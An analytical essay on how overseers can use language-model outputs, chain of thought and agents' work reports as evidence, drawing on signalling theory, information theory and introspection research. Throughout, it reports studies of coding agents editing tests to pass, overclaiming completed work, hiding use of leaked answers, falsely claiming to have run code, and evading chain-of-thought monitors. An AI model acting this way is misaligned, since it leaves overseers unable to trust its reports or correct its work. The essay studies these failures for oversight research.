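# Language Model Outputs as Evidence for Human Overseers

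## What overseers read, and what they want to learn from it

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question, write out reasoning before the answer, describe the work it has just done, state how confident it is, or describe itself. Developers, customers, regulators and the automated monitors that act for them have to judge what the model is doing and whether to trust it. For these overseers, the model's own text is usually the most plentiful evidence and sometimes the only evidence. They depend on it most with agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them open files, run commands and work alone for long stretches. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so its report often becomes the main account of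 what it changed.

The text deserves that role if it is informative, meaning that it gives an overseer reason to hold more accurate beliefs about a stated question than they held before. True text can be uninformative. If an agent ends every job with "all tests pass", the statement will often be true, but a reader who has noticed the habit learns nothing from it. Text can also be sincere, meaning that it agrees with what the model represents as true, and still be false because the model has the facts wrong.

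### From a prompt to a sentence

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. Each layer updates every token's list, incorporating information from the tokens before it. The numbers inside the stack are called the model's activations. From the final layer's activations at the last token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure, hundreds of times for a page of prose.

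Researchers can track a token's probability through a model's layers before the model outputs it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures the probability of the answer at every second layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, that probability ended between 8 and 125 times as high as it began, depending on the task, and in 12 of 14 set-ups more than 80% of the rise came in the last 13% of the layers. So even this method barely detects the answer in most of the layers, and an ordinary reader sees only the token the model outputs.

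A language model generates text the same way whatever the subject. It produces both "Paris is the capital of France" and "I checked the file twice" as sequences of likely tokens, and nothing in the architecture requires statements about the model to depend on an inspection of the model. Training may still make them depend on one, but whether it does is an empirical question.

Training sets the probabilities in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it by people, and so learns how people talk about their work and their minds. Approval training rewards it for text that human raters, or a model of their preferences, judge good. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards it for results that a program can confirm, such as a correct sum or software that passes its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude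 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Anthropic pretrained the model on web pages, other datasets and text from other models, engages crowd workers who choose between responses, and used reinforcement learning in coding and computer-use environments.

The check in a checkable task only approximates what the developer wants. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual coding environment. Its builders find a bug in a public repository along with the historical fix, reset the code to just before the fix, and give the model the bug report. The model earns the reward if its finished code passes hidden tests. A correct repair will normally pass, but a program may also pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected values, or by exiting early with a success status. Training strengthens whichever behaviour earned the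 reward. Anthropic audited the computer-use environments in its training mix and concluded that around half rewarded such shortcuts or left room for them. In their basic form, none of these rewards measures whether the model's account of its own work is accurate, though raters may well prefer accounts that look accurate.

### Four distances from the computation

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an overseer may see into four access tiers, ordered from closest to the model's computation to farthest from it.

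| Tier | What the overseer sees | Who usually has it | What the step to this tier can lose or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Activations | The developer, and anyone who runs an open model | Loses nothing yet, but the numbers need special tools to read |
| II | Raw chain of thought: the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer | The developer, users of open models, some customers | Loses whatever the model computed without writing it; can add reasons that played no part |
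| III | A processed trace, such as a provider's summary | Customers of closed models | Loses hedges, backtracking and self-correction; can add coherence and unsupported claims |
| IV | The final explanation in an interface or report | Everyone | Can favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over fidelity |

Li and colleagues ran experiments only on activations and raw traces, so the table's entries for the last two tiers rest on argument rather than measurement. If an agent's raw reasoning contains "this probably works, but I haven't run it on the old database", a summary that reads "fixed the database error" leaves out the missing test, which the overseer needed to know about. Raw traces can also be flawed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that on grade-school mathematics, with no monitor present and no pressure on the reasoning to look good, correct answers often came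 with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems.

The model writes the final answer with its raw reasoning still in context, so the answer can contain content missing from the provider's summary of that reasoning.

Which tier a customer gets is a commercial decision. According to vendor documentation that *Beyond Training* (2026) collected in May 2026, Anthropic's interface could return reasoning in full or in summary, and left it out by default for the Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. Google displayed raw reasoning in a developer console but exposed it less clearly to other software. The developers read more than their customers do. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought as a core goal of its research. Monitorability is roughly an observer's ability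 to detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI also stresses there the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading it.

In addition to the four tiers, overseers of an agent can read the log of commands it issued and the output that came back. The machine produced that output, not the model, so the log is the natural standard for checking the agent's report.

An overseer can also ask for more text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several ways to do this. The overseer can ask the same model a follow-up question, or show it its own transcript as if it were someone else's, which may remove its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The overseer can also give the transcript to a different, more capable model, or use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions from another model's activations.

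A probe is one of two basic tools that work directly on activations. It is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property in the activations, such as whether the model is describing a security flaw. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In one case study by Li and colleagues, classifiers that saw only the text did about as well as the probes.

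Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. A researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. If adding a supposed "this code is broken" direction makes the model stop reporting success, that is evidence that the direction can influence the report.

### What the overseer wants to know

Overseers read a model's outputs to answer at least five questions: what the model did, why it did it, what it treats as true, how confident it is, and what it will do next. Text that is good evidence for one question can be useless for another, because each question has its own standard of correctness.

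An agent's actions are the easiest thing to check, because they are logged. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had entered the agent's context. Even by this lenient measure, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In real coding sessions, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they annotated.

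Overseers can make these comparisons without a theory of why the agent wrote what it wrote, but the comparisons don't explain why either. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's explanation leaves out what drove its answer. Overseers can't check such an explanation against a log of commands, because the log doesn't record what drove the answer.

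Overseers may also want to know whether a model believes what it says, which its output alone may not show. In one chat session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 wrote two candidate strategies for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The model had no means of running code, so the claim was false. To find out whether the model represented the claim as false, Anthropic examined its activations. A tool that translates activations into English returned phrases such as "never actually ran it in the session". If the translation is right, the claim was insincere as well as false, and someone reading only the chat could not have distinguished the insincerity from confusion.

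Anthropic tests confidence separately. On a closed-book quiz that lets the model decline to answer, Mythos 5.1 answered more often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On MASK, a benchmark that elicits a belief and then presses the model to contradict it, Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs much more often than other recent Claude models, even though it recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

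When overseers read a model's outputs to predict what it will do next, they can judge that evidence by whether the predictions come true. In May 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour. Such reasoning would help an overseer predict what the model will do, even if it left out some of the behaviour's causes.

### "I fixed the bug and changed no tests"

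Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a program, and the fixed program must pass a set of tests. The agent works alone for an hour, the tests pass, and it reports, "I fixed the bug and changed no tests."

The developer has some reason to wonder. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) rewrote tests to contradict the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of tasks built from real repositories, even with a prompt the researchers had tuned to discourage cheating. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on that set, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. These results come from 2025 models on deliberately impossible tasks, and newer models look better on related measures. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is much less prone than any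 earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, and that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims completion less often than its predecessors.

The agent claims both that it repaired the bug and that it left the tests alone, and either claim can be false while the other is true. An agent can edit the tests and still repair the bug; *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts such a run as reward hacking even when the solution proves correct. An agent can also leave the tests alone and write code that recognises them instead of repairing the bug. An edited test file doesn't by itself prove that the agent cheated. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests, and a search for added skip markers and faked passes found none.

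The report can leave out something the developer would want to know even if both claims are true. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the repository, for example in a later release of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time.

The sentence informs the developer only if the state it reports exists, the model has access to that state, the text depends on it, and the developer can use the text.

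The claim "changed no tests" is definitely true or false, depending on the history of the test files. "I fixed the bug" is less definite, since a repair can work under some conditions and fail under others, or do nothing at all. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added calls to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The agent had added the calls, but the routine they invoked discarded every database command, and the user got the same errors after restarting. A statement of motive, such as "I left the tests alone because you asked me to", also assumes that some state inside the model acted as that motive, and there may be no such state.

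An agent can lack access to facts about its own work for ordinary reasons. It may have edited a test early in a long session and no longer have the record in its context, or a subagent may have made the edit. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Motives and beliefs are harder to access because no log records them. To report on them better than an outsider could, a model would need privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

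Dependence means that the agent would have written something else if it had changed a test. An agent that ends every job with the same assurance fails this condition, however often the assurance is true. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, quantifies this failure. There is some evidence, though the counts are small, that an admission of failure deserves more belief than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, all nine reports that contradicted the record claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

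How much an overseer learns also depends on the reader. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning traces repetitive and hard to follow, especially around self-corrections, and relied instead on web searches and their own knowledge. Automated readers' results also vary with the procedure they use. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether work reports contained unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With a procedure built around known patterns of false claims, it caught 87% from the same reports and logs, with fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. Faithfulness concerns the link from computation to reasoning text, and monitorability concerns the link from that text to a monitor's verdict. They argue that evidence for one does not establish the other.

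The developer can check half of the agent's sentence by comparing the test files before and after, without needing any of the four conditions to hold. The agent's assurance then adds nothing. Comparing files won't show why the agent acted as it did, or whether it represented the bug as fixed. The overseer has to answer those questions from the text and, with the right access, the activations behind it.

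## When a message carries information

How much "I changed no tests" should change a developer's estimate of whether an agent tampered with the tests depends on how often the agent would write the same thing after changing one. Suppose an agent tampers with the tests in 10% of its runs and admits it in only 10% of those. In all other runs, including every clean one, it denies tampering. The likelihood ratio of a denial is its probability given tampering (0.9) divided by its probability given a clean run (1), which is 0.9. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of tampering by this ratio gives the odds after a denial. The odds go from 1:9 to 0.9:9, so the probability of tampering falls from 10% to 9.1%. If the agent admitted 95% of its tampering instead, the ratio would be 0.05, and the same denial would lower the probability to about 0.55%.

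In both cases, an admission proves tampering, assuming the agent never confesses after a clean run. If the agent that admits 10% of its tampering also confessed falsely in 1% of its clean runs, the probability of tampering after an admission would be only about 53%.

Mutual information averages over everything the agent might report. If Y is whether the agent tampered and M is its report, then I(Y;M) is the sum of P(y,m) · log₂[P(y|m)/P(y)] over all combinations of the two. Before reading the report, the developer has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about tampering, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. On average, the report removes 0.034 bits if the agent admits 10% of its tampering, and 0.42 bits if it admits 95%.

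| | Agent admits 10% of its tampering | Agent admits 95% of its tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a denial | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability of tampering after a denial | 9.1% | 0.55% |
| Information in a denial | 0.0007 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Information in an admission | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Share of runs that end in an admission | 1% | 9.5% |
| Average information per report | 0.034 bits | 0.42 bits |

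At the 10% admission rate, nearly all of the 0.034 bits comes from admissions, which the developer sees once in a hundred runs. The denials in the other ninety-nine runs provide almost no information.

The developer usually knows something already, so a report is useful only for what it adds. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;M|X), measures how much the message M reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. Once the developer has compared the test files, this quantity is zero. What the developer already knows also determines how likely tampering seems before the report. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, it cheated on 54% of them. If tampering were equally common, a denial from an agent that admits a tenth of its tampering would still leave the probability of tampering above 51%.

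None of this is visible in a single report. The admission rate is a property of a population of runs, and a developer can estimate it only from runs in which someone checked the tests independently. The estimate applies to real work only if the agent reports there the same way it did when people were checking.

### How signals come to depend on the world

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of how a sign can come to track a state of the world. Planer and Godfrey-Smith note in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020) that one of his first examples was the lantern code associated with Paul Revere, in which one lantern meant that the enemy was coming by land and two meant by sea. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal to a receiver, who sees only that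 signal and can take an action that affects them both.

Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the smallest signaling game. It has two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, and both players earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Two codes earn the full payoff. They match the messages to the states in opposite ways, and nothing about the messages favours either code. Once the players have settled on one of these codes, neither can gain by being the only one to change, so the code is an equilibrium. Each message then carries exactly one bit of information about the state.

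Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of the situation. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or simple learning can also establish signals with meaning. In the learning version Freeborn describes, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for messages, and the receiver has an urn for each message, filled with balls that stand for acts. Each draws a ball at random from the relevant urn. When the act fits the state, both return the ball they drew and add another of the same kind. Lucky early matches make one code more likely, and further successes reinforce it. A network in training is more like these urns than like Lewis's rational players, because reward changes what it tends to output and no step requires an intention to communicate.

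Skyrms also proposed a measure of what information a signal carries, in addition to how much. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes this informational content as a list that gives, for each state, the logarithm of the factor by which the signal changes that state's probability. Over the states "tampered" and "clean", a denial has the content ⟨−0.14, +0.01⟩ from the agent that admits 10% of its tampering, and ⟨−4.2, +0.14⟩ from the agent that admits 95%. The same words have different content because content depends on the sender's whole pattern of use.

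Godfrey-Smith objects that someone who has to act needs to know how the world probably is, and gains nothing more from knowing how much the probabilities changed. He suggests using the list of probabilities after the signal. An overseer can use both. The probabilities after the report help in deciding whether to accept the code, and the size of the change shows whether the report was worth reading. He also suggests measuring how far a signal leaves its receiver from the truth by taking the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the state that actually holds. By that measure, a false denial misleads the developer more when the agent's reports are more reliable. It leaves the developer 3.5 bits from the truth if the agent admits 10% of its tampering, and 7.5 bits if it admits 95%.

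### Information and function

Smoke carries information about fire, though nobody sends it. The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning, and spots mean measles in the same way. He distinguished it from non-natural meaning, as when three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. Spots can't mean measles in a patient who doesn't have it, but three rings mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty. For Grice, non-natural meaning depends on a speaker intending the audience to recognise what the speaker is trying to get across.

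A model's text can be evidence either as a sign or as testimony. Suppose an agent's reports run longer when its repair has failed. Length is then evidence of failure, just as spots are evidence of measles, and an overseer can use it without believing the report or deciding whether the model has intentions. Treating "I changed no tests" as testimony requires the further assumption that the sentence is supposed to convey something and could do so incorrectly.

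An account of content based only on information has trouble explaining how a signal can be false. Godfrey-Smith discusses fireflies that imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males who respond. If the flash indicates only what it correlates with, it indicates a receptive female or a hungry predator, and so it is never false. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that information-based accounts have traditionally struggled with misrepresentation, and that Skyrms's account, as it stands, does too.

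The alternative is to look at what keeps a signal in use. Ruth Millikan and others locate a sign's content in how its consumers act on it, when acting that way has helped to maintain the practice. A vervet monkey's alarm call means "snake" because running for cover in response has helped when there were snakes, even if most calls are false alarms. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) turns this idea into a definition of functional content. A message has functional content only if a selection process holds the sender and receiver at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to that message differently from at least one other. Its content is then the state, or weighted mix of states, that stabilises this behaviour by making it benefit both sender and receiver.

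A signal can have informational content without having any functional content. Shea and colleagues describe a sender that gives every state its own signal and a receiver that always responds with the worst possible act. The signals carry as much information as they would if the receiver always chose the best act, but they have no functional content because nothing about the arrangement would sustain it.

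The function of the coding agent's phrase "changed no tests" depends on what kept it in use. If training or selection kept the phrase because relying on it served readers well when the tests were intact, a denial after tampering is false in the functional sense, even if denials have become so automatic that they carry almost no information. If raters simply liked reports that contained the phrase and never looked at the tests, it is doubtful that intact tests helped keep it in use. The model would still have learned the wording from people, who use it to mean that the tests are unchanged. An overseer can therefore establish that the sentence is false in ordinary English without having shown that its function in the model was ever to inform anyone.

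### When the sender wants something else

Lewis's players want the same outcomes. Skyrms considered games in which their interests partly conflict, including one with three states where the sender uses a single message for two of them. The receiver can't tell those two states apart, so it picks a compromise act that gives the sender 10 and itself 8. If it had known which state held, it would have picked an act that gave the sender 2 and itself 10. Skyrms called this deception. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because the message means "state 1 or state 2", which is true, and the sender has only declined to be more specific. Overseers meet both false messages and true messages that leave out useful detail, and a check for false statements will catch only the false ones.

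Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much vagueness a given conflict of interest produces. They assumed cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the reader can't verify. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the standard example. The state θ, which could be the quality of a repair, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reader chooses an estimate y and loses (y − θ)², so the reader wants to match the state. The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants the estimate to be too high by b, the sender's bias.

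An exact code isn't stable when the sender is biased. If the reader took precise figures at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55 whenever the state was 0.50, and the reader would soon have reason to stop trusting the figures. A code can be stable if the sender reveals only which interval contains the state and the reader chooses the midpoint. This requires that a sender whose state lies on the boundary between two intervals be indifferent between their midpoints. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, where b is the sender's bias.

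The interval lengths must add up to 1, which limits what the sender can convey. With a bias of 0.05, each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one before. Three intervals fit, with lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cuts fall at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four don't fit, because the required increases alone add up to 1.2. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the cuts for N intervals as i/N + 2bi(i − N), where b is the bias and i runs from 1 to N − 1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, two intervals would have to differ in length by at least 1, the entire range, so the sender can convey nothing.

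Three intervals of these lengths convey about 1.4 bits, and a longer or more eloquent message conveys no more. The finest distinctions are at the low end of the scale, where the sender would rather not be. There is also always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the reader ignores every message and the sender, with no reason to do otherwise, sends messages unrelated to the state. The same thing happens when an agent ends every job with the same assurance and the developer has learned to skip it.

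Michael Spence described one solution in 1973, in a model of the job market. A qualification can signal ability, even if it teaches nothing, as long as less able candidates find it harder to obtain. In Garrido-Merchán's general version, the difference in difficulty must be large enough that the worse type doesn't find imitation worthwhile. Most of what a language model can add to a report fails this condition. A longer explanation or a more earnest tone takes the agent the same number of tokens whether or not it tampered. An offer to run the original tests from a fresh copy of the repository comes closer to meeting the condition, because an agent that changed the tests to make its code pass risks a visible failure.

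That offer works largely because the developer can check the outcome. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) traces theories of disclosure, which cover such cases, to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In these models, the sender can withhold evidence but can't forge it. A seller with the best goods will show proof of their quality. Buyers then think less of sellers who show nothing, which gives the seller of the next-best goods a reason to show proof too, and so on until buyers take silence as a sign of the worst goods. By this logic, the developer has grounds for suspicion if an agent could attach a record of the test files but doesn't. This assumes that the agent chose to leave the record out, and the omission is uninformative if nobody trained it to attach one.

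### A trained model need not play the game

All of these games assume a sender that chooses messages to get the response it wants, and a language model need not be such a sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in the sender's role of the Crawford–Sobel game, told them the state, the payoffs and a bias of up to 0.12, and collected 39,569 replies. The models mostly announced the state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, where the theory allows only two intervals, their messages scored 0.82 on a scale of mutual information that runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure, compared with 0.18 for the best equilibrium. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff made a negligible difference.

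Taken literally, these announcements misreport the state, but they are almost fully informative because a reader who knows the habit can subtract the offset. In the agent example, at the 10% admission rate, most denials are true but provide almost no information. An overseer who rewards only truth could end up preferring the less useful text.

The experiment doesn't establish that models are honest, because its reader was a statistical procedure fitted to each sender's own messages. With such a reader, the sender loses less by disclosing fully than by sending coarse intervals. When the models were told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the sender's loss rose in 29 of 32 comparisons. Some models could use the strategic code, since the four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, whereas the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues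 acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts.

Training could make messages less informative even if the models wouldn't do so on their own. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the game by reinforcement, and their messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew. Garrido-Merchán makes the stronger claim that an informative code that isn't an equilibrium won't survive training, whatever the architecture. That may be true of agents trained against each other on these payoffs until neither can improve. It is much less clear for a language model that learned to report from human text and was then trained on several kinds of reward, none of which matches the payoffs in the example. The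 games are probably best read as a guide to what training could select for, and whether approval training actually discourages admissions would have to be tested.

It's also unclear which game to use. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a reporting policy before it sees the state. Garrido-Merchán gives the usual example, in which 30% of defendants are guilty and a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. If investigations are perfectly accurate, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. If the prosecutor commits to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, a flagged defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts everyone flagged, which is 60% of defendants. A trained model resembles this sender in one respect, because its weights fix its reporting habits before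 the run starts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues nevertheless prefer to use cheap talk, arguing that an AI adviser can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Overseers are somewhere between the two cases, since they can't read the policy off the weights but can estimate it from many runs.

Text can also affect behaviour without conveying anything useful. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small open models play repeated games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Across all games, messages cut the rate at which players switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. The drop was almost as large in a game where a rational player would have no use for the message, because one action is better whatever the partner does.

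### How much a monitor can gain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, avoid assumptions about the sender's aims and ask only what a reader could extract. Let X be the prompt, Z the model's chain of thought, O its output and Y the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code games its tests. Compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also sees the reasoning. Each names the most probable value of Y, and δ is the difference between their accuracies. Anwar and colleagues prove that

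0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X)),

with the information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

The proof first bounds the gain from any one piece of reasoning by the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities with and without it. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Averaging that divergence over all the reasoning the model might write gives the mutual information.

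The proof doesn't require Z to be a chain of thought, so the bound also applies to the coding agent's final report. At the 10% admission rate, the report carries 0.034 bits (0.0235 nats) of information, and the bound on the gain is 0.217. The true gain is 0.01, because without the report the developer's best strategy is to guess "clean" every time, which is right in 90% of runs, and with the report the developer is also right in the 1% of runs where the agent confesses. At the 95% admission rate, the bound is 0.77 and the true gain is 0.095.

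At the 10% rate, the bound is loose mainly because the theorem averages over reports before taking the square root, which inflates the result when a few rare messages carry nearly all the information. Bounding each report separately and then averaging would give 0.052. The first step of the proof also makes the bound twice as large as necessary. Probabilities sum to one, so an increase in one means an equal decrease across the others, and only half of the summed differences can count towards the monitor's guess. Correcting for that gives √(I/2), or 0.108, which is still more than ten times the true gain. The corrected bound is nearly exact when the starting odds are even and each message shifts them slightly. When tampering is rare, it is a poor estimate of the gain, though a value near zero still rules out a useful monitor.

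Accuracy doesn't capture everything an overseer gains from a message. Suppose 10% of runs are tampered with, and a vague remark appears in 30% of tampered runs and 10% of clean ones. Seeing the remark raises the probability of tampering from 10% to 25%, and its absence lowers it to 8%. The best guess is "clean" either way, so δ is zero. But a developer who can audit only a few runs would still benefit from starting with those that contain the remark.

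Anwar and colleagues also test a hopeful argument about reasoning models. Earlier work by Emmons and colleagues had found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can't solve without writing out their reasoning. If the reasoning is needed for the task, it must carry information about the output. But that information splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

Some of the information that reasoning carries about an output concerns the property the monitor is checking for, and the rest concerns other features of the output. An agent's reasoning could determine its choice of algorithm, function names and file layout without indicating whether it edited a test. Information about the output is therefore necessary for a monitor to gain anything, but it isn't sufficient. It can also be present when the reasoning didn't produce the answer, as when an explanation is written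 to fit an answer already reached. Anwar and colleagues nonetheless use the amount of this information as a training reward, and report that it helps keep reasoning readable to monitors.

A real monitor falls short of the ideal one, and in this theory its error has two parts. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting, from the prompt and the reasoning, what the model will output. The elicitation error is its error in judging whether a given output has the property. If the two errors, each measured as an average divergence, add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal monitor's.

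A model that reasons in a private code creates an information gap between itself and its monitor, which disappears if the same model serves as its own monitor. *Truthful AI Advisors* reports a similar gap that arose without a private code. GPT-5.5, told that the equilibrium had seven intervals, stated them exactly in 80% of its messages in one condition. The messages were in plain English, but the original decoder put interval labels and interval endpoints on a single numerical scale and scored them at 0.17 for information. A decoder that read each format correctly scored them at 0.54.

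Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more for current models, which have limited skill at using hidden codes. They point to monitors misled by plausible rationalisations or hijacked by instructions planted in the text. Yang and colleagues improved GPT-6 Astra's performance by giving it a better checking procedure, which is consistent with elicitation error. Overseers can address such errors without changing the model they oversee.

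The necessity theorem also assumes that Y is a property of the output. If it is, someone who could examine the output perfectly would learn nothing more about Y from the reasoning, so a monitor reads the reasoning only because it is easier to interpret or available sooner. Tampering with tests fits this assumption. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their causal model applies to properties of the model or its computation, such as situational awareness. Motives raise the same difficulty. An agent may leave the tests alone because the developer asked it to, or because it expected someone to look. The code is the same in both cases, so an overseer who wants to know the motive could learn it from reasoning that carries no information about the output.

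## Whether models can report their own internal states

The developer could ask the agent why it left the tests alone, but the agent would answer fluently whether or not its answer had anything to do with its internal states. People have a similar problem. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often confabulate, meaning that they invent plausible explanations of their own behaviour. In other experiments, people failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped the outcome of a choice they had made. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites this history as a reason to hold models' self-reports to strict controls.

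### What would count as introspection

For an overseer's purposes, a self-report should be accurate and should depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. It should also show that the model has privileged access to that state, by revealing more than an outside observer could infer.

A report can pass one test and fail the others. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The description is accurate, but the model learned to give it in training and does so without inspecting itself. A model that researchers have steered to obsess about some subject may recognise the obsession after a few sentences by reading its own text, as anyone else could.

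Privileged access is hard to define for a language model. The text and the weights together determine the activations, so an observer with both and enough computing power could work out any state the model is in. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore limit the observer's resources. They say a model introspects if its report is more reliable than any process a third party could run with no more computation than the model used.

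Singh and colleagues add the condition that the model must represent something about its own state, such as "my answer was a guess", and produce the report from that representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large. The rule could be very reliable without representing the state as a state. An overseer who only wanted to know about alterations could still use it. The condition matters more to someone who hopes that success at one kind of report will carry over to others, since there is no reason to expect a rule built for one signal to work for another.

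### Self-prediction and its limits

One test of whether a model has privileged access to its own states is whether it predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second on the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model did better. The second had comparable evidence about the first model's habits, so those habits alone don't explain the difference. The paper acknowledges that the first model could be simulating itself by computing what it would answer and reporting the result, which would give it an advantage over the second. An overseer could use these predictions to learn what the model will do, but they need not include any information about why.

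The advantage doesn't extend to every subject. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found that the fairly small models they tested failed to introspect about their own knowledge of language. Song, Lederman and colleagues considered models' reports of their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. A high temperature leaves traces in the text, so a second model reading the same text may judge the setting as well as the model that wrote it. They showed that apparently successful reports of temperature can fail to meet their stricter definition of introspection.

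Some experiments seem to avoid this problem by taking the correct answers from the model's activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) chose a direction in a model's activations, sorted sentences into two groups by their position along it, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Success at this task may not require the model to read its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or beat the model. When they replaced the direction with an arbitrary one unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

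Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in an experiment on conflicting beliefs. They gave models evidence against facts the models knew, such as the capital of France, and asked them to report how strongly each belief was represented in their activations, on a three-level scale. Llama 3 70B chose the right level for the original belief 46% of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication that the prompt contained a conflict, was right 50% of the time.

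### Reports of learned preferences

A researcher can rule out such shortcuts by giving the model a disposition that nobody could guess. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the features of each option, and the models then reported the weights accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) extended the experiment to study where the accuracy comes from.

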